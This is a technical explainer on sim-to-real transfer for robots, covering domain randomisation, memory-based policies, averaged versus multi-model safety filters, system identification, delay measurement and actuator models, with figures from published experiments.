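Two early projects show what engineers vary in practice. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) describes training a robot arm to push a puck to a target. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes training a five-fingered hand to turn a block to a series of orientations.

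| Quantity | Arm (Peng and colleagues) | Hand (Andrychowicz and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Puck's coefficient, 0.1 to 5 | 0.7 to 1.3 times the standard value |
| Mass | Arm links, 0.25 to 4 times the standard value; puck, 0.1 to 0.4 kg | Hand and block, 0.5 to 1.5 times the standard value |
| Contact geometry | Table height, 0.73 to 0.77 m | Block size, 0.95 to 1.05 times the standard value |
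| Latency | 40 ms between commands, plus a random extra averaging 1 to 8 ms | Random delays and slack in the motors |

The shape of the distribution matters as well as its range. Peng and colleagues drew friction on a logarithmic scale, so about 18 per cent of the draws fell below 0.2. A uniform distribution over the same range would have put only 2 per cent there.

Contact gets the least variation. Both early projects used MuJoCo throughout and left its rules for computing contact forces unchanged. However, *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a study of a Unitree Go1 robot dog, also randomises how strongly the feet bounce.

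### Policies with memory

A policy that receives only the present state has to choose a command that is acceptable on every floor. A policy with memory can adapt to the floor it is on. Peng and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory $z_t$ from step to step:

$$u_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid x_t, z_t), \qquad z_t = z(u_{t-1}, x_{t-1}, u_{t-2}, x_{t-2}, \dots).$$

If a push moves the puck less than usual, the network can record this in its memory and push harder next time. Training favours memories that help the policy adjust to mass and friction, even though the network isn't explicitly trained to estimate them. Andrychowicz and colleagues found evidence of this in their network. After it had handled a simulated block for five seconds, they could tell from its memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80 per cent of cases.

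Memory also helped on real hardware. Peng and colleagues' arm succeeded in 25 of 28 pushes with a recurrent network and in 8 of 12 with a memoryless one. The hand completed a median of 13 rotations in a row with memory and about 3 without it. Liu's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* describes a related method that first trains a "teacher" policy that receives the true parameters. A "student" policy then learns to imitate the teacher from recent sensor readings alone.

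A policy with memory can infer only the properties that have affected the motion so far. If a delivery cart accelerates at 2 metres per second squared under a force of 100 newtons, its mass is 50 kilograms, so one push is enough to determine it. Friction, as the Cassie jumps showed, can't be inferred until something slips, so the cart may not get a useful measurement of it until its first emergency stop.

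### From a pushed puck to a walking humanoid

Both early projects retrained their policies with some of the randomisation removed and tested them on the real robot.

| Randomisation removed | Arm: successful pushes | Hand: median rotations in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 28 | 13 |
| All | 0 of 10 (and no memory) | 0 |
| Time between commands | 5 of 17 | – |
| Sensor noise | 3 of 12 | 8.5 |
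| Puck friction | 13 of 27 | – |
| Mass of the arm's links | 14 of 22 | – |
| All physical parameters | – | 2 |
| Motor slack, delays and other missing effects | – | 2 |

The samples are small, but the effect of randomisation is too large to be chance. For the arm, varying the timing seems to have mattered more than varying the mass. The policy also had a 91 per cent success rate with a packet of crisps stuck under the puck, a change that nobody had simulated.

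Training the hand with randomisation took about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with 3 years in a single simulator. Even so, a large performance gap remained. The median was 50 rotations in simulation, the most the test allowed, and 13 on the real hand, where individual trials ranged from 1 to 50.

Randomisation sometimes needs a more accurate simulator first. In *Sim-to-Real* (2018), a four-legged robot called Minitaur fell over immediately when it ran a policy trained in the basic simulation. After the researchers added latency and a more accurate motor model to the simulator, the robot galloped at 1.34 metres per second in simulation and 1.18 in reality. In 2019, OpenAI's robot hand manipulated a Rubik's Cube after training with automatic domain randomisation, which widens the range of each randomised parameter as the policy improves. *Physical AI* notes that this result also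 relied on sensors inside the cube, months of training and a conventional program that chose which faces to turn.

The strongest evidence for randomised training now comes from walking robots. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a network trained entirely on thousands of simulated humanoids with different physical parameters. Ten real robots then walked using the same network, without individual tuning. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) describes widespread industrial use of four-legged and humanoid robots that learned to move in simulation. These results show that randomised training can produce policies that tolerate differences between robots and floors.

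Walking may suit the method unusually well, though. A walking robot can correct a small slip with its next step, and Figure's robots adjust their motor torques about a thousand times a second, which compensates for errors in the simulated motors. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, observes that simulation training works less well for many other tasks. *Closing the Reality Gap* attributes the slower progress of robot hands to the difficulty of modelling touch sensors and motors. Figure's announcement doesn't include a rate of falls, which a safety engineer would need.

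### Robots that transferred without it

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, trained a four-legged Laikago robot to walk without varying the simulator's physics, and it also walked in reality. Earlier researchers had failed to transfer similar gaits directly to the same kind of robot. Xie and colleagues traced the difference to giving their policy an estimate of the body's velocity and using soft joint controllers.

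Randomisation was neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer to this robot. Even with randomisation, transfer failed without the velocity estimate or with joints four times stiffer. With stiff joints, the robot sometimes kicked a foot backwards because the policy moved it as if it were already on the ground.

Randomisation also made a trotting policy slower, at 0.9 metres per second compared with 1.1 without it. Varying the robot's mass in training did not make the policies more tolerant of extra mass. The exception was latency, where randomisation did help. A policy trained without randomisation failed once the delay exceeded 17 milliseconds, but one trained with only the delay randomised, up to 20 milliseconds, tolerated 32. Xie and colleagues recommend finding out which errors matter and randomising only those.

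Their tests also show that a tolerance measured in simulation can transfer poorly to a real robot. Using a pacing gait, in which both legs on one side move together, the simulated robot could carry about 20 extra kilograms and climb a 13-degree slope. The real robot managed 8 kilograms and 4 degrees.

### When theory predicts success

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove that randomisation can work without any real data. They measure a policy's shortfall, the difference between its return on the real robot and the best return possible there. With a fixed number of candidate simulators, the shortfall over a run of $H$ steps grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{H}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The average shortfall per step therefore shrinks as the run gets longer.

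The first part of the proof is short. Suppose some policy has a shortfall of at most $C$ in every simulator. The randomised policy has the highest average return, so its shortfalls $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_M$ satisfy

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Delta_i \le C .$$

Shortfalls can't be negative, so the shortfall in the simulator that matches reality is at most $MC$. To find a suitable $C$, Chen and colleagues construct policies that learn about their surroundings as they act. In the simplest case, the policy needs memory because it tries informative commands, eliminates the simulators that don't fit the results, and then behaves optimally for the one that remains.

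The theorem has two assumptions that matter for safety. It assumes that some simulator matches the real robot exactly, or nearly so in the version for infinitely many simulators, and that the robot can get from any state to any other in a limited expected time. Without the second assumption, the shortfall can grow in proportion to $H$, as badly as for a useless policy. A robot arm can usually move back to where it was, but the theorem does not cover the irreversible failures that safety filters exist to prevent, such as a cart hitting someone.

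### What the ranges leave out

The real robot may lie outside the chosen ranges. *Physical AI* warns that even a range containing the true value is of little use if training almost never samples values near it. Suppose ten parameters matter, and a simulator is realistic only if each falls within the right fifth of its range. With independent uniform draws, about one episode in ten million would be realistic. Chen and colleagues' bound for infinitely many simulators also weakens when realistic simulators are rare, because it divides by the probability of drawing one close to the truth.

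Several variants use real data to choose the distribution. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes SimOpt, which adjusts the distribution until simulated motions match real ones, and BayRn, which searches for the distribution whose policies earn the highest return on the real robot. In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) study a version that fits the distribution to existing recordings. They prove that the fitted distribution narrows to the real robot's parameters as data accumulate, provided that one of the simulators matches the real robot and the recordings can distinguish it from the others.

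Wider ranges are the simple alternative, but they make learning harder and the policy more cautious (*Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Engineers can instead put the effort into measuring the robot, and *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) examines this trade-off under a fixed budget. *Crossing the Gap* (2020) suggests that policies trained with fewer kinds of variation can transfer just as well.

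Errors in the form of the model are harder to cover. The real hand's tendons pull on its joints and its soft fingertips deform, but the simulator applied torque directly to the joints and treated the fingertips as rigid. Andrychowicz and colleagues say that such effects are difficult or impossible to model in a rigid-body simulator. They added small random forces to the block to compensate, but some failures came from things the simulator did not include, such as a block's edge catching in a screw hole. The hand also completed only a few rotations of a sphere, perhaps because the researchers had not randomised the settings that affect rolling.

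Shortcuts in contact solvers also cause errors that randomising friction cannot correct. A pen held in softened simulated contact creeps downward at every friction coefficient, so randomising friction never produces a simulator in which the pen stays still.

### What an average return allows

The objective $J$ averages over simulators, so a policy can score highly while failing in every simulator of a rare kind. Suppose a policy that drives a cart fast earns 10 points per delivery and loses 100 in a crash, and it crashes on every slippery floor. If 1 per cent of the simulated floors are slippery, it averages 8.9 points. A slower policy that never crashes and earns 7 points per delivery scores lower, so training selects the fast one. If the real warehouse has a slippery floor, the fast policy crashes every time.

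Some variants optimise the worst outcomes instead. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) trains a four-legged robot to maximise the average of its worst quarter of outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. By this measure the fast cart scores 5.6 and the slow one still scores 7, so training would select the slow cart. But if only 0.5 per cent of floors were slippery, the fast cart would score 7.8 and training would select it again. Using a tail average reduces the tolerance for rare failures but doesn't remove it, and the result still depends on how often the engineers chose to simulate slippery floors.

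Making the simulators more accurate doesn't necessarily solve this. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a case in which randomisation produces an unsafe policy even though every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality. Engineers should at least report results for each group of conditions as well as the overall average, as *Physical AI* advises. A separate figure for slippery floors would reveal the problem with the fast cart.

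### The average robot in a filter's model

An engineer might hope to make a filter's dynamics model robust in the same way, by fitting one network to data from all the randomised simulators. If the network receives only the state and the command, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average over the simulators:

$$F^*(x,u) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, F_\xi(x,u) \;\big|\; x,u \,\big],$$

where $F_\xi$ is the next state in the simulator with parameters $\xi$. This average may not match any real robot.

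Suppose half the training data come from floors with a friction coefficient of 1.0 and half from floors at 0.3. Under full braking, the cart slows at 9.81 metres per second squared on the first kind and 2.94 on the second. The network learns the average deceleration, 6.38. From 4 metres per second it predicts a stop in 1.25 metres, but the cart takes 0.82 metres on the high-friction floor and 2.72 on the low-friction one. The prediction is shorter than the average of the two true distances, 1.77 metres, because stopping distance rises more and more steeply as friction falls.

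A policy can avoid this problem by braking early enough for both floors, but the filter uses the predicted distance to check whether a late command is still safe.

The network could instead predict a probability distribution for the next state. Fickinger and colleagues define such a pooled model by averaging the simulators' transition probabilities, and they assume that it matches the real robot only when all the probability is on the true parameters. A pooled model can also badly understate uncertainty over several steps. A real floor keeps roughly the same friction throughout a stop, but if the filter samples each 10-millisecond step independently, it in effect draws a new friction value every time, and the errors largely cancel.

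After 0.4 seconds of full braking from 4 metres per second, such a filter predicts a speed of 1.45 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The true speed is 0.08 on the good floor and 2.82 on the slippery one. The slippery floor is the dangerous case and made up half the training data, yet its true speed is more than six standard deviations above the prediction.

A dynamics model with memory can avoid some of this by inferring the floor from recent motion, as the policies do. But after gentle driving, that motion fits both floors equally well, so the model still predicts average braking in the first emergency.

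### Keeping a set of models

The alternative is to keep the simulators separate. Engineers choose $N$ sets of parameters, fit or derive a dynamics model for each, and compute a barrier function $h_i$ for each model. The filter then accepts a command only if it satisfies every condition:

$$\nabla h_i(x)\cdot\big(f_i(x)+g_i(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha\big(h_i(x)\big), \qquad i=1,\dots,N .$$

If the real robot behaves exactly like one of the models, that model's condition provides the original guarantee. The other conditions only make the filter more restrictive.

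With an obstacle 1 metre away and no delay, a filter that uses both floor models limits the cart to 2.4 metres per second. A filter that uses the average model allows 3.6 metres per second, but at that speed the cart would need 2.2 metres to stop on the slippery floor. On the good floor, 4.4 metres per second would have been safe, so the two-model filter gives up almost half the possible speed there. Adding models also increases the computation, and the models' conditions may conflict, so that no command satisfies them all.

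The idea of preparing a robot for many possible dynamics predates today's randomised training. Peng and colleagues describe earlier work in which Igor Mordatch and others planned motions for a small Darwin robot, choosing motions that would succeed across a set of dynamics models. The computation was too slow to run while the robot moved, so they had to plan the motions beforehand.

A filter can recover some speed by dropping models that observations rule out, much as Chen and colleagues' theoretical policy does. To tell the two floor models apart, the cart would have to brake harder than 2.9 metres per second squared, ideally on a clear stretch of floor.

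Theory gives some support for considering the worst case when data are scarce. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares the approaches for linear systems with quadratic costs, a standard test problem in control theory. With a well-chosen distribution, randomisation improves with more data at the fastest possible rate, but only matches a controller designed for the single best estimate. With little data, robust control, which designs for the worst plausible model, performs better because it can stabilise a system known only roughly.

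A set of models still does not cover errors that all its members share, such as contact errors when they all run on the same engine. Engineers could cover some of these errors by including engines with different contact rules.

### What remains after transfer

Most transfer experiments report speed or success, but two studies from 2026 also measured safety. In *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation*, Hughes (2026) trained a gripper policy with domain randomisation and other standard methods, then raised the real table by 6 millimetres. With a rigid gripper, the robot lifted the object in 36.7 per cent of trials and triggered a safety stop in 53.3 per cent. With the same policy and a mechanically compliant gripper, which gives way when it presses on something, the robot lifted the object in 63.3 per cent of trials and triggered a safety stop in 16.7 per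 cent.

A compliant gripper reduces the harm from a prediction error without improving the prediction. If the gripper acts like a spring and presses 6 millimetres too far, it exerts 60 newtons at a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, but only 6 newtons at a stiffness of 1,000. The compliant gripper made the robot safer even though it matched the simulator's rigid gripper less well. A filter whose dynamics model came from the rigid simulation would need a new model for the softer gripper.

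In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to fly a drone around cylindrical obstacles. They randomised the drone's starting state and the positions of the obstacles, but describe no randomisation of the drone's physics. They then tested the policy over 100 flights in Gazebo, a second simulator with more detailed dynamics and a separate flight controller.

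The drone's error score for following its intended velocity rose by only 13 per cent, but the average deepest intrusion into an obstacle rose from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres, and the worst was 97.1 millimetres. An engineer who checked only the tracking score would have missed most of this change. Tan and colleagues measured intrusion at the drone's centre of mass, so its arms and propellers would have reached further in.

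Tan and colleagues repeated a tenth of these test cases on a real drone without any intrusion. That is encouraging, but even if one flight in four would intrude, ten flights in a row would all be clean about 6 per cent of the time. On a separate circuit of 12 legs, the drone reached every target but entered an obstacle by 8 centimetres on one leg. The obstacles in the policy's input were virtual cylinders, which the physical objects only approximated. Tan and colleagues suggest enlarging the obstacles during training to allow for the difference between the two simulators. A 10-centimetre margin would have exceeded every intrusion in these Gazebo and real flights, but the error could be larger in other conditions.

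## Measuring the real robot and correcting the simulator

A filter that allows for every plausible floor, payload and delay has to keep the robot slow. Measuring the real robot rules out many of these possibilities, so the filter can let it move somewhat faster. In this process, called system identification, engineers run the robot through motions whose results depend on the unknown parameters, record the commands and the response, and fit the parameters until the model reproduces the recording. They then validate the model on new motions, because a wrong model can still match the data it was fitted to.

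### From excitation to validation

Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, applied these steps to three four-legged robots. They held each robot in the air, so that unmeasured ground forces couldn't distort the results, and moved all its joints at once. Each joint followed a chirp, a wave whose frequency rises steadily, in this case from 0.1 hertz to as much as 10 hertz. The 53-kilogram ANYmal could be tested only up to 2 hertz on its mounting.

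For each joint, they fitted an inertia, a damping that grows with speed, a friction and an offset in the measured angle. One delay for the whole robot brought the total to 49 numbers for twelve joints. They ran 4,096 copies of the simulator in parallel, each with a different guess $p$, and replayed the recorded commands in all of them. An evolutionary search kept the guesses with the smallest error

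$$\ell(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left\| q_i^{\text{real}} - q_i^{\text{sim}}(p) \right\|^2$$

and tried new ones near them. This took 10 to 24 hours per robot on one graphics processor.

To validate the result, they repeated the test on one robot with joint controllers more than twice as stiff, and sent another robot random step commands instead of a chirp. The simulated joints still followed the real ones closely, so the model had generalized beyond the original recording.

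Bjelonic and colleagues also tested a single motor with known weights attached. With the motor's own compensation software switched off, the fitted inertia was within 2 per cent of the calculated value for the bare motor and within 15 per cent with a weight on an arm. But on the assembled robot, the fitted inertia at one hip was four times the value expected from the motor alone. They attribute most of the excess to errors in the design drawings of the leg, so the fitted inertia, like the friction coefficients fitted to cube tosses, included the effects of errors elsewhere in the model.

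Some parameters can't be separated however much data engineers collect. Leaving out friction, a joint with inertia $I$ and damping $d$, whose controller has stiffness $P$ and damping $D$, obeys

$$I\ddot q + d\dot q = P(\hat q - q) - D\dot q ,$$

where $\hat q$ is the commanded angle. Doubling $I$, $d$, $P$ and $D$ together leaves the motion unchanged. Bjelonic and colleagues therefore took $P$ and $D$ as known and fitted only the rest.

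### Mass and inertia by least squares

Mass and inertia are the easiest parameters to fit, because the equation of motion is linear in them. Suppose a robot link swings from a joint without friction, at an angle $q$ from hanging straight down. The motor torque is

$$\tau = I\,\ddot q + (ml)\,g\sin q ,$$

where $I$ is now the link's inertia about the joint, $m$ its mass and $l$ the distance to its centre of mass. The motion may be complicated, but at each instant $\ddot q$ and $g\sin q$ are simply measured numbers. The torque is their weighted sum, and the unknown weights are $I$ and $ml$.

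A whole robot without contacts works the same way:

$$M(q)\,\dot v + c(q,v) = Y(q,v,\dot v)\,\varphi = \tau .$$

The list $\varphi$ has ten numbers for each body: its mass, three for the mass times the position of its centre, and six for its inertia. $Y$ depends only on the measured motion and the robot's known geometry. Stacking the equations from many instants gives the least-squares estimate

$$\hat\varphi = (Y^\top Y)^{-1} Y^\top \tau ,$$

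which a computer finds in one calculation, without a starting guess. Chae An, Christopher Atkeson and John Hollerbach described this approach for robot arms in 1985. The inverse exists only if the motion distinguishes all the parameters. For the swinging link, only the product $ml$ affects the torque, so no recording can separate $m$ from $l$.

Suppose the delivery cart's driving force is $F = ma + dv$, where $d$ is now the drag in the bearings. The cart needs 104 newtons when it travels at 1 metre per second and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 58 newtons when it travels at 2 metres per second and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared. Only a mass of 50 kilograms and a drag of 4 newtons per metre per second fit both measurements.

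With noisy data, least squares can return an impossible body, such as one with negative mass. Inertia has a less obvious limit: a body's moment of inertia about one principal axis can't exceed the sum of the other two. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, enforce all these limits with a single condition,

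$$B = \begin{bmatrix} \Sigma & s \\ s^\top & m \end{bmatrix} \succ 0, \qquad \Sigma = \tfrac12 \operatorname{tr}(\mathbf I)\,\mathbb 1 - \mathbf I ,$$

where $\mathbf I$ is the inertia matrix, $\mathbb 1$ the identity matrix, $s$ the mass times the position of its centre, and $\succ 0$ means that every eigenvalue is positive. They write $B$ as a product $UU^\top$, in a form that satisfies the condition automatically, so their search tries only bodies that could exist.

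The least-squares formula needs measured torques, which many robots can't provide, and parameters that act as weights on known terms. Friction can act as a weight while a joint slides, because it opposes a known direction of motion, but when the joint sticks, friction can take any value up to its limit. The effect of backlash, the play between gear teeth, depends on which side of the gap the teeth last touched. A delay shifts the whole command signal in time instead of scaling one of the terms. For these parameters, engineers usually try many candidate values in simulation and compare the results with the recording. This takes longer and can settle on wrong values that fit almost as well as the right ones.

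Engineers can also take the motors off the robot to test them. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) describes mounting single motors on a bench that measures their output torque. The resulting model has separate terms for static and sliding friction, backlash and an error in the angle sensor.

### Choosing informative motions

How accurately engineers can estimate a parameter depends on the motion they record. Let $f$ be the model's prediction of the next state, $\theta$ the unknown parameters and $\sigma$ the size of the random errors. The Fisher information matrix is approximately

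$$\mathcal F = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t \frac{\partial f(x_t,u_t;\theta)}{\partial\theta} \left(\frac{\partial f(x_t,u_t;\theta)}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top} .$$

The Fisher information $\mathcal F$ is large when a small change in the parameters would visibly change the motion. By the Cramér–Rao bound, the covariance of any unbiased estimate is at least $\mathcal F^{-1}$. Suppose engineers know a cart's drag and measure its driving force with random errors of 10 newtons. A hundred readings then determine its mass to within about 10 kilograms at an acceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared, and to within half a kilogram at 2 metres per second squared.

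Sobanbabu and colleagues use this matrix to plan their experiments. They first fit the robot's parameters to ordinary recorded movements. They then use these estimates to search for a sequence of commands that minimises the trace of $\mathcal F^{-1}$, record the robot as it follows the commands, and fit the parameters again. The commands go to a walking policy that already works, because a policy trained only to gather information might move erratically.

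The tests used a Go2 robot dog carrying 4.7 kilograms, about a third of its own weight, and a G1 humanoid. Policies trained in the fitted simulators did 42 to 63 per cent better than the alternatives on tasks such as precise jumps. The robots had no feedback about their position in the room, so they couldn't correct errors in distance or direction while moving. This makes the tests more sensitive to model error than most policy tests, though they don't bound the error near the edge of a safe set.

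### Measuring delay

*Sim-to-Real* measured latency on the four-legged Minitaur by sending a motor a brief spike and timing how long the sensors took to report movement. The delay was 3 milliseconds for the small processor that controlled the motors and typically 15 to 19 milliseconds for the computer that ran the walking policy.

If the same computer sends the command spike and receives the sensor's report, one clock is enough to measure the total delay. To separate the command delay from the sensor delay, engineers have to timestamp events at both ends and synchronise the clocks. A filter's predictor needs the total, because the measurement is already old when it arrives and the command takes more time to act.

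The delay varied partly because the computer's operating system did not guarantee timing. Its control loop ran at 150 to 200 cycles per second, so each cycle took 5 to 6.7 milliseconds. At 4 metres per second, the delivery cart would travel 6 centimetres in 15 milliseconds and 7.6 in 19. That difference is small, but 15 to 19 milliseconds was only the typical range, and a filter has to allow for the longest delay. A few test spikes could easily miss it. The researchers trained their policies with delays of up to 40 milliseconds.

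Engineers can also identify delay from a robot's response to vibrations of different frequencies. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026), damping mainly determines the size of a motor's response at low frequencies, and inertia determines how quickly the response shrinks at high frequencies. Delay appears as a phase lag, the fraction of a cycle by which the response trails the command. A pure delay of $T$ seconds causes a lag of $360\,fT$ degrees at a frequency of $f$ hertz. The fitted delay was 3 milliseconds, which produces a lag of 11 degrees at 10 hertz and 54 degrees at 50 hertz.

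Bjelonic and colleagues' search gave a delay of 7.5 milliseconds on two of their robots. This is a single value for the whole recording, so it doesn't show how the delay varied between cycles.

Engineers don't always add a measured delay to the simulator. *The Open Ant* (2026), a paper on an open-source research robot, reports that one type of motor responded a full time step late, but that the simulator did not yet include this delay. In earlier experiments, a policy had exploited simulator inaccuracies of this or another kind by making rapid, jerky leg movements that carried the simulated robot forward but not the real one.

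### Models of the motor

Early evidence that motors and delay matter came from Minitaur. The researchers took the robot apart, weighed its parts, and first modelled its motors with the textbook formula

$$\tau = K\,\frac{V - K\dot q}{R},$$

where $V$ is the applied voltage, $R$ the electrical resistance and $K$ a constant of the motor. The real robot often sank to the ground under controllers that worked in this simulation, because the torque of a real motor levels off at high current. They replaced the straight-line relation between current and torque with one that levels off too.

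They then trained 100 controllers in each of three settings and ran the best three from each setting on the robot, three times each. Controllers from the basic simulator did badly, even when the training included random pushes. Controllers trained with the pushes, the new motor model and the measured latency did about as well on the robot as in simulation. Without either the motor model or the latency, the controllers didn't work on the robot.

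ANYmal's motors are harder to describe because each one drives its joint through a spring. An earlier formula-based model had nearly a hundred parameters. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) replaced it with an actuator network, a small neural network that predicts the torque at a joint. Its inputs are the joint's velocity and the difference between its commanded and actual angles, each taken at the current moment and 10 and 20 milliseconds earlier. This history lets the network account for delays and for internal states that no sensor measures.

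Researchers recorded less than four minutes of stepping at varied speeds while someone pushed the robot by hand. Sampling twelve joints 400 times a second gave them over a million examples. On recordings kept out of training, the network's average torque error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for a model of a perfect motor. Its error rose to 0.97 on movements made by the finished walking policies. A safety filter would change the movements again, most of all in emergencies, so the error is likely to rise further then.

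Policies trained with the network could walk, while those trained with the perfect-motor model fell without taking a single step. So did policies trained with a formula-based model that the researchers had tuned for more than a week.

Six years later, Bjelonic and colleagues compared a simulator using their 49 fitted parameters with the manufacturer's current actuator network for ANYmal. They fitted the parameters to 20 seconds of joint angles, without torque sensors. In the air, the fitted simulator followed the real joints more closely than the network, whose predictions at one joint were off by about 5 degrees. On the ground, policies trained with either model walked at about 0.85 metres per second when commanded to walk at 1. The clear difference in prediction error had almost no effect on walking, so walking tests alone wouldn't have shown which model was better for a filter.

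The researchers no longer randomised the robot's own dynamics in training, but still randomised ground friction, because a recording made with the robot in the air contains no information about the floor.

*Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to model one highly geared motor. It uses a differentiable simulator, which computes how each parameter affects the simulated motion, so a program can use these gradients to improve the parameters. The table gives the average angle error over 10-second test movements. One milliradian is about 0.06 degrees.

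| Model | Data used to fit it | Error (milliradians) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Torques from a test bench, mostly at steady speed | 14.2 |
| Three physical parameters | Recorded motion | 8.7 |
| Neural network with about 1,200 parameters | Recorded motion | 7.5 |
| Learned correction to the commands | Recorded motion | 7.2 |
| A separate torque for every time step | The test motion itself | 2.9 |

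Three parameters captured most of what a much larger network could learn. The bench-trained network did worst, probably because data collected at steady speeds contains little information about rapid changes. The last row suggests that the other models still miss real effects, though it isn't a usable model itself because it requires the answer in advance. All the models except those in the last two rows compute torque from only the present command, angle and velocity, so they can't represent effects that depend on the past.

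Kovalev and colleagues repeated the three-parameter fit from 25 random starting points and got a motor stiffness of 3.684 newton-metres per radian, with a standard deviation of 0.013. This is good evidence that the search works, but the stiffness could still be off by more than a third of a per cent, because all 25 runs used the same recordings and the same simplified model.

They also fitted the simulator's motor settings to measurements from a small walking robot, miniPi, and used them to train a policy without randomisation. In 7-second trials with this policy, the robot walked 1.64 metres and turned 27 degrees off course. With a policy trained on the simulator's default motor settings, it walked 1.12 metres and turned 109 degrees off course. Nobody had tuned the defaults by hand, so the comparison shows the benefit of fitted settings over untuned ones.

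### Errors that no parameter can correct

Fitting a simulator's parameters can only reproduce motions that its equations allow. *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2024) compared simulated and real flights of an eight-rotor drone. The real drone strayed about twice as far from its path as the simulated one. One clear mismatch was that the autopilot turned the real drone to face each waypoint, while the simulated drone kept a fixed heading. No value of mass or drag would correct this mismatch. A network trained on simulated flights to predict the drone's next state made large errors where the real drone turned, which helped locate the mismatch.

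A residual model can correct errors of this kind without anyone having to write down their cause. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, apply the correction to the command before it enters the simulator:

$$x_{k+1} = F_{\text{sim}}\big(x_k,\; u_k + \Delta(x_k,u_k)\big).$$

To train the network $\Delta$, the researchers start the simulator in a state recorded on the real robot and apply the recorded command plus the network's correction. They reward the network for bringing the simulator to the next recorded state and penalize large corrections. If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, for instance, the network learns to reduce the commands. The researchers then retrain their policy in the corrected simulator and run it on the robot without $\Delta$.

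Because $\Delta$ depends on the state, it can represent a motor that is weak only in some positions, or a leg that behaves differently from the other. For comparison, Gao and colleagues fitted a set of constant parameters: three for the shift in the body's centre of mass (one for each direction), one for its mass and two for each joint's controller. They first compared the methods using two simulators, one of which stood in for the real robot. The table gives the average position error of the humanoid's body parts, in millimetres, when the same commands were replayed.

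| Correction | After 0.25 s | After 0.5 s | After 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 33.3 | 80.8 |
| Fitted parameters | 19.4 | 32.1 | 77.6 |
| Learned correction to the next state | 24.4 | 36.5 | 68.1 |
| Learned correction to the command | 19.9 | 26.8 | 37.9 |

Correcting the command halved the error over one second but did not reduce it over a quarter of a second. The correction would therefore help a predictive filter that plans a second ahead more than a filter that checks a barrier condition.

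Real data were much harder to collect. A correction for all 23 joints needed more than 400 recorded movements, and the vigorous motions overheated the motors and damaged two robots. Gao and colleagues therefore corrected only the four ankle joints, where a mechanical linkage makes the simulator especially inaccurate, and recorded 100 movements. With the correction, the real robot's error fell from 61 to 50 millimetres during a kick, and from 159 to 112 millimetres during a movement that was not in the training data. They compared the method on the real robot only with an uncorrected policy, so it isn't known whether fitted parameters would have done as well.

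A correction $\Delta$ to the command can produce only motions that some command could produce. While a robot is in the air, its motors can't change the path of its centre of mass, so $\Delta$ can't correct an error in that path. A correction to the next state doesn't have this limit, but in Gao and colleagues' tests it overfitted, and its errors grew as the simulation ran.

Putting $\Delta$ into a filter raises another difficulty. The quadratic program in the first section requires dynamics of the form $f(x)+g(x)u$, and a network that takes $u$ as an input generally breaks this form. Engineers can restore it by restricting the correction to $\Delta = A(x)u + b(x)$, with networks for $A$ and $b$. The dynamics become

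$$\dot x = \big(f + g\,b\big) + g\,(\mathbb 1 + A)\,u ,$$

which can still represent a weak motor. Far from its training data, though, a network's correction can take almost any value, while a fitted mass remains a mass. Kovalev and colleagues make a similar point about validating residual models. SHIELD, a safety filter for humanoids, uses a residual model in the filter itself.

### How much to measure

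Time on a real robot is limited, so engineers have to decide how much to measure and how much to leave to randomisation. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* describes a controlled test of this choice on a pendulum. The "real" pendulum was also simulated, with a mass of 2 kilograms and a length of 1.5 metres. The learning program wasn't given these values and started from estimates of 1 kilogram and 1 metre.

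The researchers varied the number of recorded runs used for fitting, from none to 50, and the width of the randomisation, from zero to 50 per cent either side of the estimate. For each of the 25 combinations, they trained ten policies with different random seeds, and they tested all 250 on the hidden pendulum. All the returns are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

| Recorded runs | Average return without randomisation |
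|---|---|
| 0 | −771 |
| 5 | about −420 |
| 10 | −344 |
| 50 | −337 |

The first ten runs gave 98 per cent of the improvement from 50. Once the program had any measurements, policies trained at the estimated values did best, and the widest randomisation lowered the return by 165 to 198 points. Without measurements, even a range wide enough to include the true pendulum gave a return of only −749. The exact numbers depend on the set-up. With less sensor noise, five runs were enough, and with more noise it took nearly 50.

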